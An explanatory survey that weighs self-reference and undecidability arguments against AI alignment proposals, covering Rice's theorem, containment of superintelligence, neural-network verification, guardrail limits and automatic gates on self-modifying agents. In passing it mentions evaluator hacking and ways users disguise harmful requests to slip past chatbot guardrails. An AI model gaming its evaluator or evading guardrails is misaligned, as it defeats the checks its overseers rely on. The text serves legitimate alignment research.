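# Self-reference arguments against AI alignment proposals: which hold and which fail

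## What is a self-reference argument, and when does it defeat an alignment proposal?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people want, including systems more capable than the people who build them. An alignment proposal is a plan for solving part of that problem. One proposal is to verify a system by proving, before anyone runs it, that it will do no harm. Another is to have the system verify its own successor, which is the system it builds or turns itself into, before the successor takes over. A third would have other AIs oversee a system that is too fast or too complicated for people to follow.

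A self-reference argument is an argument that an alignment proposal must fail because it refers to itself. For example, a verifier would have to be right about programs that contain the verifier, a system that vouches for a successor with the same way of reasoning would be vouching for its own reasoning, and an AI overseer would need an overseer. Some of these arguments rest on a theorem that does rule something out. Others lose their force once somebody exhibits a self-consistent answer, and a few describe a chain that can stop. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) attacks all three plans and attributes every failure to a single obstruction, which overlooks these differences. Telling the arguments apart requires looking at the construction that the genuine ones share.

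### A program that does the opposite

Suppose a company has a checker that takes the text of any program, always finishes, and returns either "safe" or "unsafe", where "safe" means that the program will never delete a certain file. Somebody writes a program, Contrary, that runs the checker on Contrary's own text. Contrary deletes the file if the result is "safe" and stops without deleting it if the result is "unsafe".

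The checker always finishes and returns either "safe" or "unsafe" for Contrary. If it returns "safe", the file disappears, so the checker has approved a bad program and is not sound (a sound checker never approves a bad program). If it returns "unsafe", Contrary is harmless, so the checker has rejected a good program and is not complete (a complete checker never rejects a good program). So no checker of this kind is right about every program.

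This is a diagonal argument, a proof that constructs an object that obtains a given procedure's verdict on itself and then does the opposite, which makes the verdict wrong. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) use the same construction against an automatic gate that reviews updates to an AI agent. They construct an update that is an improvement if the gate rejects it and not an improvement if the gate accepts it. They also list three conditions the proof requires. The gate must always finish, because the update runs the gate and might otherwise never do anything. Whether an update is an improvement must depend on what the program does, not on how its text is written. Finally, there must be both a better and a worse behaviour for the update to switch between.

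The result rules out only a universal checker, one that always halts and is right about every possible program. Each checker has its own Contrary, but a second checker may classify the first one's Contrary correctly by running the first checker and using its output.

### How a program can contain its own text

Contrary needs access to its own text, which looks impossible because a text containing a full copy of itself plus some instructions would be longer than itself.

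The logician Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem removes the worry. Let *f* be any mechanical procedure that turns program texts into program texts and always finishes. Then some program *n* behaves exactly as the program *f*(*n*) does. To obtain Contrary, let *f* turn a text *e* into the program "run the checker on *e* and do the opposite". The theorem then gives a program *n* that behaves like *f*(*n*), which runs the checker on *n* and does the opposite.

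The trick behind the proof already works in English. Take the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation", write it down in quotation marks, and then write it again without them. The resulting sentence (it is due to the philosopher W. V. Quine) contains no "this sentence". It gives a recipe for assembling a sentence, and anyone who follows the recipe assembles that very sentence. For a program, start with a template that has one blank:

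> Take the text in the blank. Insert that text into its own blank. Run the checker on the result and do the opposite.

Filling the template's blank with the template's own text gives a program that, when run, inserts the template into itself and so produces its own source code in finitely many steps. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) points out that the corresponding construction in arithmetic, where a sentence refers to its own code number, is also a finite substitution and not a circular definition. Two programs can also hold each other's source code this way, as Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano note in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), and that will matter for agents that try to predict one another.

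### The halting problem

If Contrary runs forever where it used to delete the file, the argument shows that Alan Turing's halting problem is unsolvable. No procedure can report correctly, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* doesn't need Kleene's theorem, because it numbers the programs and gives them numbers as input. Suppose a program computes *h*(*x*, *y*), which is 1 if program *x* stops on input *y* and 0 if it does not. Then we can build a program *g* that, on input *x*, computes *h*(*x*, *x*), stops if the result is 0, and otherwise loops forever. Let *j* be *g*'s number. If *g* stops on *j*, then *h*(*j*, *j*) is 0, which means that *g* does not stop on *j*. If *g* does not stop on *j*, then *h*(*j*, *j*) is 1, which means that it does. Both cases are contradictions, so no program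 can compute *h*.

We can still confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but if it never stops, we wait forever without an answer. Rice's theorem, which the next section covers, extends Turing's result from stopping to every non-trivial semantic property. A semantic property is a property of what a program does rather than how its text is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

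### The pattern behind the examples

Lawvere's *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (1969, reprinted 2006) derives results of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski from one short theorem. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003) restates the theorem using only sets and functions.

We can make a numbered list of things to ask about and a list of rules for answering, numbered the same way. A corner of the table of answers might look like this.

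| | thing 1 | thing 2 | thing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rule 1 | yes | no | yes |
| rule 2 | no | no | yes |
| rule 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The entries on the table's diagonal are yes, no, yes. Reversing each one gives no, yes, no. This new sequence is also a rule for answering, but it isn't in the table, because it differs from rule 1 about thing 1, from rule 2 about thing 2, and from rule 3 about thing 3. Reversing the diagonal of a longer table would also give a rule that isn't in that table.

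For the general version, write *f*(*s*, *t*) for the answer that rule *t* gives about thing *s*, and let α be any transformation of answers. Define a new rule by

*g*(*t*) = α(*f*(*t*, *t*)).

Suppose *g* is already on the list, as rule number *t*₀. Then *g*(*s*) = *f*(*s*, *t*₀) for every *s*, and putting *t*₀ in the place of *s* gives

*f*(*t*₀, *t*₀) = *g*(*t*₀) = α(*f*(*t*₀, *t*₀)).

So α maps the answer *f*(*t*₀, *t*₀) to itself, which makes this answer a fixed point of α.

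The theorem has two uses. The first is to show that fixed points exist. If every rule for answering appears on the list, then every allowed transformation of answers has a fixed point. Kleene's theorem is an example, and the logician Robert Soare, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, recommends picturing its proof as "a diagonal argument that fails", because the diagonal meant to lie outside a table of programs turns out to be one of its rows. The second use is to prove impossibility. If some allowed transformation has no fixed point, then some rule is missing from the list. "Not" is such a transformation, since it swaps yes and no. As Yanofsky remarks, any collection of two or more answers has some transformation without a fixed point, so the first use is informative only when the allowed transformations are restricted, for instance to computable or continuous ones.

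Yanofsky denies that any of this is paradoxical. A village whose barber shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves does not exist, and neither does a universal checker. He also shows that the argument does not need the diagonal, because changing one entry in each row works wherever that entry lies, and he leaves open whether self-reference is essential.

A self-reference argument needs evidence that its construction is possible in the system under discussion. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* makes this point about mathematical logic, and it matters even more in alignment, where people often offer a loose resemblance to Gödel's argument in place of a proof. The questions to check are whether the candidate program can obtain the verdict on itself, whether it can act on that verdict, and whether anyone requires an answer in every case.

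### Four ways out

If the answers are probabilities instead of yes and no, the counterpart of "not" takes *p* to 1 − *p*, which has a fixed point at one half. Fallenstein and colleagues give the example of a machine that consults an oracle on whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than one half, then returns the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability, the machine returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that threshold both answers count as correct. Oracles of this sort are called reflective oracles, and a later section covers them. In *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, SamEisenstat (2017) proved that with a reflective oracle, a single list can contain every probability-assigning rule that machines with the oracle can compute. When the answers are yes and no, "not" makes such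 a list impossible. The drawback of using probabilities is that the oracle answers the machine's question about itself at random.

Adding a third answer does not help on its own. If the answers are true, meaningless and false, a transformation that takes true to false and the other two to true still changes every answer. Yanofsky uses this to reject the idea that calling the liar sentence meaningless resolves the liar paradox.

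A self-reference argument can apply even to systems too weak to run the check on themselves, if they have access to its verdict. *The gate of self-address* (Sifnaios, 2026) starts from collections of items that have a correct checker, such as statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. It then adds one component, which returns the checker's verdict on whatever item contains it. After that, no checker that always finishes is right about every item. The rest of the language is unchanged, so access to the verdict alone causes the failure.

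A time limit removes that access. If the gate of Moser and colleagues tests every candidate for up to *T* steps, the gate itself needs more than *T* steps, so a candidate that runs the gate inside itself reaches the limit before it gets a verdict. A second diagonal argument, which shows that no machine can simulate itself within its own time bound, thus protects the checker from the first. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) presents that result as an instance of Lawvere's theorem. However, the checker must have more computing power than the candidates it checks, and its guarantee covers only what they do within the limit.

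*Checks that may abstain or err on one side.* A checker can avoid the contradiction if it may also answer "don't know" and Contrary deletes the file only when the answer is "safe". If the checker answers "don't know", Contrary does nothing, so the checker has failed to approve a good program but hasn't said anything wrong. This works here, although it failed against the liar, because "don't know" makes no claim about Contrary that Contrary could falsify. Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Moser and colleagues consider a more useful gate that accepts an update only with a proof that it is an improvement. This gate never accepts wrongly, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

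A program can also abstain by never producing a result. This is why a universal program, one that can run any other program, exists despite the diagonal argument. The argument is to take the universal program's result for program *j* on input *j* and add 1, which seems to give a program that is not on the list. But if program *j* never produces a result on *j*, there is nothing to add 1 to, so there is no contradiction. SamEisenstat quotes Gödel calling this "a kind of miracle".

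A checker with strictly more power than ordinary programs, such as one equipped with a solution to the halting problem, could judge all ordinary programs correctly. It would still fail on machines as powerful as itself, and Sifnaios shows that this failure recurs at every level. He describes a trade-off in which a checker can have any two of three properties, but not all three: its verdicts are definite, its verdicts are correct, and it belongs to the same level as what it checks.

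### Brouwer's theorem in one dimension

The function 1 − *p* has a fixed point because it is continuous and maps the interval [0, 1] to itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, in its one-dimensional form, states that every such function has a fixed point.

The graph of *f* fits in a square with sides of length 1, with *p* along the bottom and *f*(*p*) up the side. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right corner, *f*(*p*) = *p*. The graph starts at the left edge on or above the diagonal, because no value is lower than 0, and ends at the right edge on or below it, because no value is higher than 1. Because the graph has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and there *f*(*p*) = *p*.

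Suppose a published forecast *p* of a traffic jam keeps some drivers at home, so that the true chance of a jam becomes 0.9 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 0.6 is then correct even after everyone has read it. This depends on the chance changing continuously with the forecast. If all the drivers stay at home when the forecast is one half or higher, and all of them set out when it is lower, the chance jumps from above the forecast to below it without ever equalling it, so no forecast is right.

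Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a fixed point exists. *Fixed Point Discussion*, an overview of such theorems for people who study AI agents, points out that the argument does not show where the fixed point is, and that when there are several, there is no principled way to choose among them. A reader adds in a comment that, in two dimensions, some computable continuous functions have fixed points, but none that a program can compute.

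### A regress is not a contradiction

The complaint that an overseer needs an overseer is instead a regress, a chain in which each step needs another of the same kind. It doesn't depend on anything doing the opposite of something else.

Many such chains are harmless. Every whole number has a successor, and this causes no problem in arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates the troubling kind with a bag of sugar. Anne borrows it from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on forever. Each person gets the sugar from someone else, but nothing explains where it came from originally. Trust in an overseer is equally unexplained if it always comes from the next overseer up. A regress is therefore harmful only if someone must complete the chain and the chain has no end.

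The chain can end in a foundation, a member that has the property without getting it from another member. An example is an overseer whom people trust for some independent reason, such as a long record or a design simple enough to read. The chain can also loop back, so that several members support one another. A third option is to accept that the chain is endless. The philosopher Ricki Bliss, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that an endless chain may still explain each of its members but leaves unexplained why there is a chain at all.

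Sometimes the premises that produce a regress also produce a contradiction, and the contradiction alone is enough for the argument. Gumbau Mezquita's tower of supervisors is an example. He argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, so no finite tower ever yields an unconditional certificate of safety. But by his own account, the diagonal argument already rules out that certificate for the system at the bottom of the tower, so the regress adds nothing. Anyone who accepts a weaker assurance about the first supervisor doesn't need to add another.

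### Three questions and four verdicts

The following sections apply the same three questions to every argument. Is the theorem true, and do its conditions hold for the proposal? Does the proposal require something the theorem rules out? If there is a way around the theorem, what are its drawbacks? Even a correct theorem can fail to defeat a proposal, for example when the theorem is about all possible programs and the proposal is about only one. The answers lead to one of four verdicts.

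| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Goes through | The theorem is true, the proposal needs what it forbids, and every known escape gives up the proposal's purpose. |
| Goes through only against a universal or exact version | The theorem defeats a demand to be right about every case, or exactly right, and spares a plan that asks for less. |
| Dissolved at a price | A fixed point or a change of setting removes the contradiction, at a cost such as random answers or an answer that no program can compute. |
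| Not a self-reference argument | The difficulty is a regress or a practical problem, and no diagonal construction stands behind it. |

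## Does undecidability mean that no AI can be verified safe?

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly. Whether a program ever stops is one such problem, and whether it ever causes harm is another. Several papers conclude from this that nobody can verify, contain or align a sufficiently advanced AI. Most of the theorems they start from are old and correct, but the papers usually go wrong when they apply a result about all programs to the one program that somebody wants to run.

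### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. "Never causes harm" is such a property, because a program that does nothing has it and many other programs don't.

To prove the theorem for this property, suppose that a checker always finishes and correctly reports, for any program, whether that program ever causes harm. Take any program M and any input *w*, and suppose we want to know whether M stops on *w*. We write a new program, H:

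> Run M on *w* without any connection to the outside world. When that run ends, open the floodgates of a dam.

If M stops on *w*, H goes on to its second instruction and floods the valley. If M runs forever, H never reaches that instruction and harms nobody. So we can find out whether M stops on *w* by giving H's text to the checker. This works for every M and *w*, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

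The same argument works for other properties with a different second instruction. A program that runs forever without doing anything is harmless, so H's second instruction had to be harmful. If that idle program lacks the property in question, the second instruction should start a program that has it. Gumbau Mezquita writes out this case.

H refers neither to itself nor to the checker. The diagonal step is in Turing's proof, which Rice's theorem relies on. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) starts instead from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and builds its test programs without self-reference. But the proof that Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable also uses a diagonal argument.

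As with halting, simulating a program for longer and on more inputs can confirm that it is harmful but not that it is harmless. Undecidability also means that every sound proof system leaves some harmless programs without a proof of their harmlessness. If some sound system had a proof for every harmless program, we could check any program by alternating between going through all possible proofs and simulating the program. Eventually we would find either a proof that it is harmless or an instance of harmful behavior. This would give us a checker for all programs, which cannot exist.

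### The containment argument

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applied this reasoning to machines far more intelligent than people. It got a lot of press attention after a journal published it in 2021. The paper calls a machine containable if some control strategy blocks the machine's actions when they would harm people and allows them otherwise. Such a strategy has to decide whether running a program R on a state of the world D causes harm. The paper uses the program H, which it calls HaltHarm, to prove that this is undecidable.

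Because H is not a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues must also assume that a superintelligent program can simulate every other program, and that its language contains at least one instruction that harms people. They consider avoiding the problem by building only restricted kinds of programs that people know how to verify. They reject this because they think a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change must be written in a fully general programming language and take the state of the world as its input.

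The assumption matters because undecidability can affect even a single program when the question covers all its inputs. Suppose R is one fixed machine that carries out whatever program it receives, including harmful instructions. Then no procedure can tell, for every input, whether R will do harm. But R is easy to prove unsafe, since it opens the floodgates when given the input "open the floodgates".

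A machine that can simulate any program doesn't have to act on what it simulates. The proof itself depends on this, because H runs M in isolation, where it harms nobody, whatever program M is.

A guard can also contain H without predicting it, by letting H run and intercepting the instruction that opens the floodgates. This works without determining whether M stops. Real harm rarely comes as one labelled instruction, so a guard for a real system must recognise a harmful action before it takes effect. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) cites a result by Ray on gates that inspect an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. Roughly, such a gate can enforce a safety policy if it can recognise, from the actions so far, that the agent has not yet broken the policy.

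### From prediction to steering

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) claims to prove that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable", and recommends that people let many differently misaligned AIs keep one another in check.

The proof is in the *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*. An agent converges if its outputs eventually settle down. For any program M and input *x*, the proof constructs an agent that simulates M on *x*. The agent's outputs become constant if the simulation halts and keep changing if it doesn't, so deciding whether the agent converges would also decide whether M halts on *x*.

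That much is right, and it shows that no procedure can predict convergence for every agent. The text then extends the result to "any LLM AI agent", meaning any agent built on a large language model. This doesn't follow, because the agents that simulate M were written for the proof. The final step, that steering an AI is impossible too "for exactly the same reason", is worse. The agent in the proof is a counterexample, since adding a rule that replaces its output with the word "done" after a thousand rounds makes it converge whatever M does.

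An earlier version, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), relies more on Gödel's theorem. It argues that a generally intelligent system will meet statements that are true but unprovable in its formal framework and will have to fall back on heuristics, which may make its behaviour unpredictable. But a program can print "don't know" whenever it fails to prove a statement within an hour, and its response to unprovable statements is then easy to predict. The experiments in the 2026 paper measured how easily provocation changed language models' stated opinions in ten debates on ethics among the models, with 1,029 comments in all, so they have no bearing on the theorem.

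### One program at a time

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, answered the containment argument within weeks of the press coverage. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers study particular programs rather than the arbitrary ones that Rice's theorem concerns. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, even if it is written in a fully general language. The containment argument also assumes that a superintelligence executes arbitrary programs, and CSER replies that designers could build an AI that doesn't.

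*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) is the most recent statement of the reply. It cites Klein and colleagues' verification of an operating-system kernel and Leroy's verification of a compiler as evidence that such proofs are feasible.

A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Consider a controller that starts with a valve shut. Every second it reads a number from an AI model and sets the valve's opening to that percentage or 50 percent, whichever is less. If no number arrives in time, it shuts the valve. Since the valve starts shut and no round opens it past 50 percent, it never opens further than that. This proof holds for every sequence of inputs, even if the controller runs forever, regardless of what the model computes or whether it ever stops. It does depend on the hardware behaving as described and on the model having no other access to the valve.

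*Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) disputes the reply, arguing that safety over all inputs remains a semantic property when only one program is under discussion, and that Rice's theorem therefore still applies. The premise is correct, but the conclusion is wrong because Rice's theorem applies to classifying an infinite set of programs. For a single program, either a procedure that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. The problem is therefore decidable, even if nobody knows which procedure to use.

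The reply also has a limit, because some harmless programs can't be proved harmless in a given system, and a designer might happen to write one of them. The remedy is to write a different program that does have a proof. It is unclear how practical this is. Nobody has such a proof for a large language model, and CSER grants that the consequences of complex programs may remain hard to foresee.

### Building only machines that halt

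Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) turn the reply into a design principle in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, a longer version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They accept that no procedure can sort arbitrary AIs into aligned and misaligned. They propose building systems from a finite set of components and operations with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. This produces an infinite family of systems, each with its own proof.

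Melo and colleagues' main requirement is that the system always halts. An ordinary neural network always halts because it consists of a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. They call this problem decidable but intractable. For example, a prompt of 40 characters at 8 bits each has *L* = 320, which gives more than 10⁹⁶ possible inputs.

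The paper's title overstates the role of halting, which is not enough on its own to make safety decidable. Consider a program that, on input *n*, runs M on *w* for *n* steps and opens the floodgates if M has halted by then. The program halts on every input, but it is harmless on all of them exactly if M never halts on *w*, so its safety is still undecidable. Exhaustive checking works because the inputs also have a fixed length.

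Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal is a filter. A judge program checks each input together with the model's output and replaces any output it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then satisfies the judge by construction, so nobody has to verify the model. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a judge, because it evaluates one output at a time and not the model's behaviour on all inputs. The filter loses some useful outputs, and it depends on the judge being correct. Melo and colleagues regard writing the judge as the main difficulty. If the output is itself a program, Rice's theorem applies again, and the judge has to reject some harmless programs to avoid accepting harmful ones.

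They also note that the guarantee is weaker for agents. An agent runs a model in a loop, so it may never halt even though each call to the model does, and a judge that evaluates single outputs does not evaluate a long series of them. They propose a counter or some other mechanism that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. They add that halting makes alignment checkable but does not make the agent aligned.

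### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite hardware

Gumbau Mezquita answers that finiteness doesn't help. The half of his paper on systems that don't modify themselves uses Rice's and Gödel's theorems for unbounded inputs, then turns to a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations among them, such as a network of computers and the links between them. Some sentences of first-order logic (the logic of "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not", applied to objects) are true in every finite structure. Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can list all of these sentences and no others, so no procedure can decide whether a given sentence is one of them.

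The proof again encodes halting. For any program M, we can write a sentence describing a complete record of M's run as a grid, with one row for each time step and one column for each memory cell. The first row is M's starting state, each later row follows from the previous one by M's rules, and in the last row M has stopped. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when M stops, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M never stops. If we had a list of all sentences true in every finite structure, we could search it for the negation while also running M. Eventually either the negation would appear or M would stop, and we would know whether M halts.

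Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that nobody can certify safety "across all possible finite hardware configurations". He argues that Melo and colleagues have shown only that configurations can be checked one at a time, whereas an AI that modifies itself may turn into any of them.

He concedes in Corollary 2 that checking one specific finite system is decidable, by exhaustive search. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also doesn't rule out a proof about all finite systems at once. It rules out a procedure that decides, for every possible specification, whether all finite structures satisfy it, much as Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for programs. A designer has only one specification to check, and it may have a short proof. For example, a proof that a sorting program works covers lists of every finite length. The next section discusses whether a check can keep up with self-modification.

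Gumbau Mezquita also points out that a finite search can be too long to finish. In his example, chess, each of the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions has a perfect answer, but no computer can find them all by exhaustive search. This difficulty is serious, but it doesn't depend on undecidability or self-reference.

### Hard to compute is not the same as undecidable

The best-known result of this practical kind concerns neural networks made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we know which units are on, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse, but *k* units can have up to 2^*k* on-off patterns. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying such a network is NP-complete. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) recounts, they encoded logical puzzles as networks, so a fast, exact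 verifier would also solve the puzzles quickly. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, every exact verifier takes impractically long on some networks. Verifiers that use approximations are fast and sound but reject some good networks.

These hardness results don't rely on a program that does the opposite of what its verifier predicts. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects several of them, including one by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of certain transformers (the architecture behind language models) is EXPSPACE-complete, which is far harder still. Großmann takes them as reasons to doubt that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended use. He also notes that they are worst-case results, so they don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision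 Problems* (2026) includes the same caveat about its own hardness results.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines undecidability, NP-hardness and the limits of testing into a trilemma. A verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. Tractability here means that the verifier's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

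One half of the argument is that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. For ReLU networks, this follows from NP-hardness. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, it follows from Rice's theorem, but Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not strictly such systems, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision.

The other half is that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete, because it can try only finitely many inputs and a system might misbehave on the rest. Agarwal illustrates this with a family of tiny classifiers. Each has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, and it outputs 1 if its input *x* is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. A classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most some boundary τ. The verifier tries *n* inputs. These cut the interval from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 pieces, so at least one piece has width 1/(*n* + 1) or more.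 Now put τ in the middle of that piece. All classifiers with θ inside the piece give the same outputs on all *n* inputs, although those below τ are aligned and those above are not. A sound verifier has to reject them all, and so it wrongly rejects aligned classifiers over a range of width at least

1/(2(*n* + 1)).

In Agarwal's example, the verifier makes nine queries, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the boundary τ is 0.05. No query falls between 0 and 0.1, so the verifier can't tell θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 and rejects both. The wrongly rejected range, from 0 to 0.05, has width 1/20, matching the formula, and contains practically every aligned classifier.

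But a verifier that can read the parameter only has to compare θ with 0.05. Even a verifier that can only try inputs needs just one query, at *x* = 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the classifier is aligned. If the output is 0, θ is 0.05 or more, and the verifier is wrong only if θ is exactly 0.05. The nine queries fail because the proof fixes them before it places the boundary, without using the property being verified. The bound also fails for a verifier that chooses each query based on earlier answers. Nine queries that each halve the remaining interval narrow θ to an interval of length 1/512, which would leave a gap of about 1/1,024 instead of 1/20.

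So the formula limits black-box testing with inputs chosen in advance. More generally, if a system can behave in any way at all on untested inputs, no finite number of tests can rule out a violation. Reading the parameters can establish more, as Agarwal's own experiment shows. She trained a small ReLU network to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square of inputs, then used interval bound propagation, a method that follows whole ranges of inputs through the network's layers and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the output. It certified the property on up to 49 percent of the square, a region with infinitely many inputs that no finite set of tests could cover. On larger portions, the bounds became too loose to show whether the property held.

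### Do Gödel and Chaitin rule out guardrails?

Guardrails are filters and rules that stop a chatbot from answering dangerous requests. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) claims to extend Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails and concludes that, whatever the policy, some prompts will evade it and make the system release harmful information.

His proof follows an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Let *x* be a prompt that the policy blocks, and consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so for each *n* the statement is true of some *x*. A program can search through all blocked prompts and all proofs until it finds a proof of the statement for some *x*, and then output that *x*. The program has to contain *n*, which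 takes about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For *n* = 1,000,000, *n* takes 20 bits, and the whole program is far shorter than a million bits. If the search succeeded, this program would output an *x* that only programs longer than a million bits can output. So the search never succeeds, and the true statement has no proof that a sound checker accepts.

This diagonal argument is correct for any sound proof checker. But the unprovable truth is about the length of programs that output *x*, not whether *x* is harmful, and no guardrail needs to know how short a program could print the prompt. Vassilev defines the set in question as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so by definition none of them gets through. His search program also goes through this set item by item, which requires a way to list the blocked prompts. A crude filter that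 blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" satisfies all the conditions of the theorem and still classifies every prompt as its policy requires.

A second theorem is meant to cover real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. Its proof has to allow for the case in which short programs can output all the blocked prompts. The statement about program length is then false, but Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove it as confirmation of the theorem. The theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify, so failing to prove a false one doesn't confirm it. With finitely many prompts, a table of correct verdicts also exists for any definite policy, although it would be far too large to write down.

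Vassilev describes the real difficulty with guardrails before he turns to the mathematics. People can hide a dangerous request in a poem, a role-play, a picture made of keyboard characters or a slowly escalating conversation, and finite rules can't cover every disguise. His practical advice is to keep searching for new attacks and updating the policy, which is sensible whether or not Gödel's work applies. Ball and colleagues, whom Großmann cites, offer a better theorem about filters. They constructed language models for which no efficient input filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. This limit is one of computing power, and it holds for the models they constructed.

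### The verdicts

| Argument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem against verification | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | It rules out a checker for all programs. A designer can choose a program that has a proof. |
| Containment (Alfonseca and colleagues) | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | It needs a machine that carries out arbitrary programs, and a control strategy that never errs in either direction. |
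| Unpredictable agents (Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues) | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | No procedure predicts convergence for every agent. The impossibility of steering does not follow. |
| Finite hardware (Gumbau Mezquita) | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | Trakhtenbrot's theorem covers all specifications together, not a given one. |
| NP-hardness of verifying networks | Not a self-reference argument | The obstacle is computing time in the worst case. |
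| Limits of testing (Agarwal) | Not a self-reference argument | The bound holds for black-box tests with inputs fixed in advance. |
| Guardrails (Vassilev) | Not a self-reference argument | The diagonal proof concerns program length. What defeats guardrails in practice is ambiguous language. |

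## Can an automatic check decide which self-modifications to accept?

A system that modifies itself becomes a new program with every change, and a proof about the old version may not cover the new one. AI agents already rewrite their own code, prompts and tools, often behind an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each rewrite. The gate may be a test suite or a second model that reviews the change. Moser and colleagues, whose gate appeared in the first section, worked out what such a gate can and cannot guarantee.

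In this model, an agent is a program *p* and a proposed update is another program *q*. The gate is a procedure *V* that reads both programs, always halts, and returns "accept" or "reject". A score *J* measures a program's true quality, and *q* is an improvement if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). The model doesn't assume that any program can compute *J*, because an agent's quality may depend on everything it would ever do. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

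### An update that is good only if the gate rejects it

By Theorem 1, no gate is both sound and complete. The proof uses the construction from the first section. The score *J*(*p*) is 1 if *p* halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current agent *p* outputs 0. The update *q* runs the gate on the pair (*p*, *q*), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects, so the gate is wrong either way.

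The same proof works for more realistic scores, such as the success rate on a benchmark or the expected reward in a simulated world.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, because "better than *p*" is a semantic property of *q* once *p* is fixed. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate. They regard this candidate as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which an agent learns what its evaluator rewards and does that instead of the task. The resemblance is loose, because an agent that games its evaluator tries to be accepted and needs a flaw to exploit, whereas the program *q* is bad only when the gate accepts it, and such a *q* exists for every gate, however well designed.

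### Searching for a single improvement

Perhaps a gate doesn't have to judge every update and could instead search a list of proposals for one improvement. Moser and colleagues call such a procedure a searcher. It receives the current agent and the program that generates the proposals, and it may read that program's code. It returns either one of the proposals or "none found". A searcher is sound if every proposal it returns is an improvement, and weakly complete if it never returns "none found" when the list contains an improvement.

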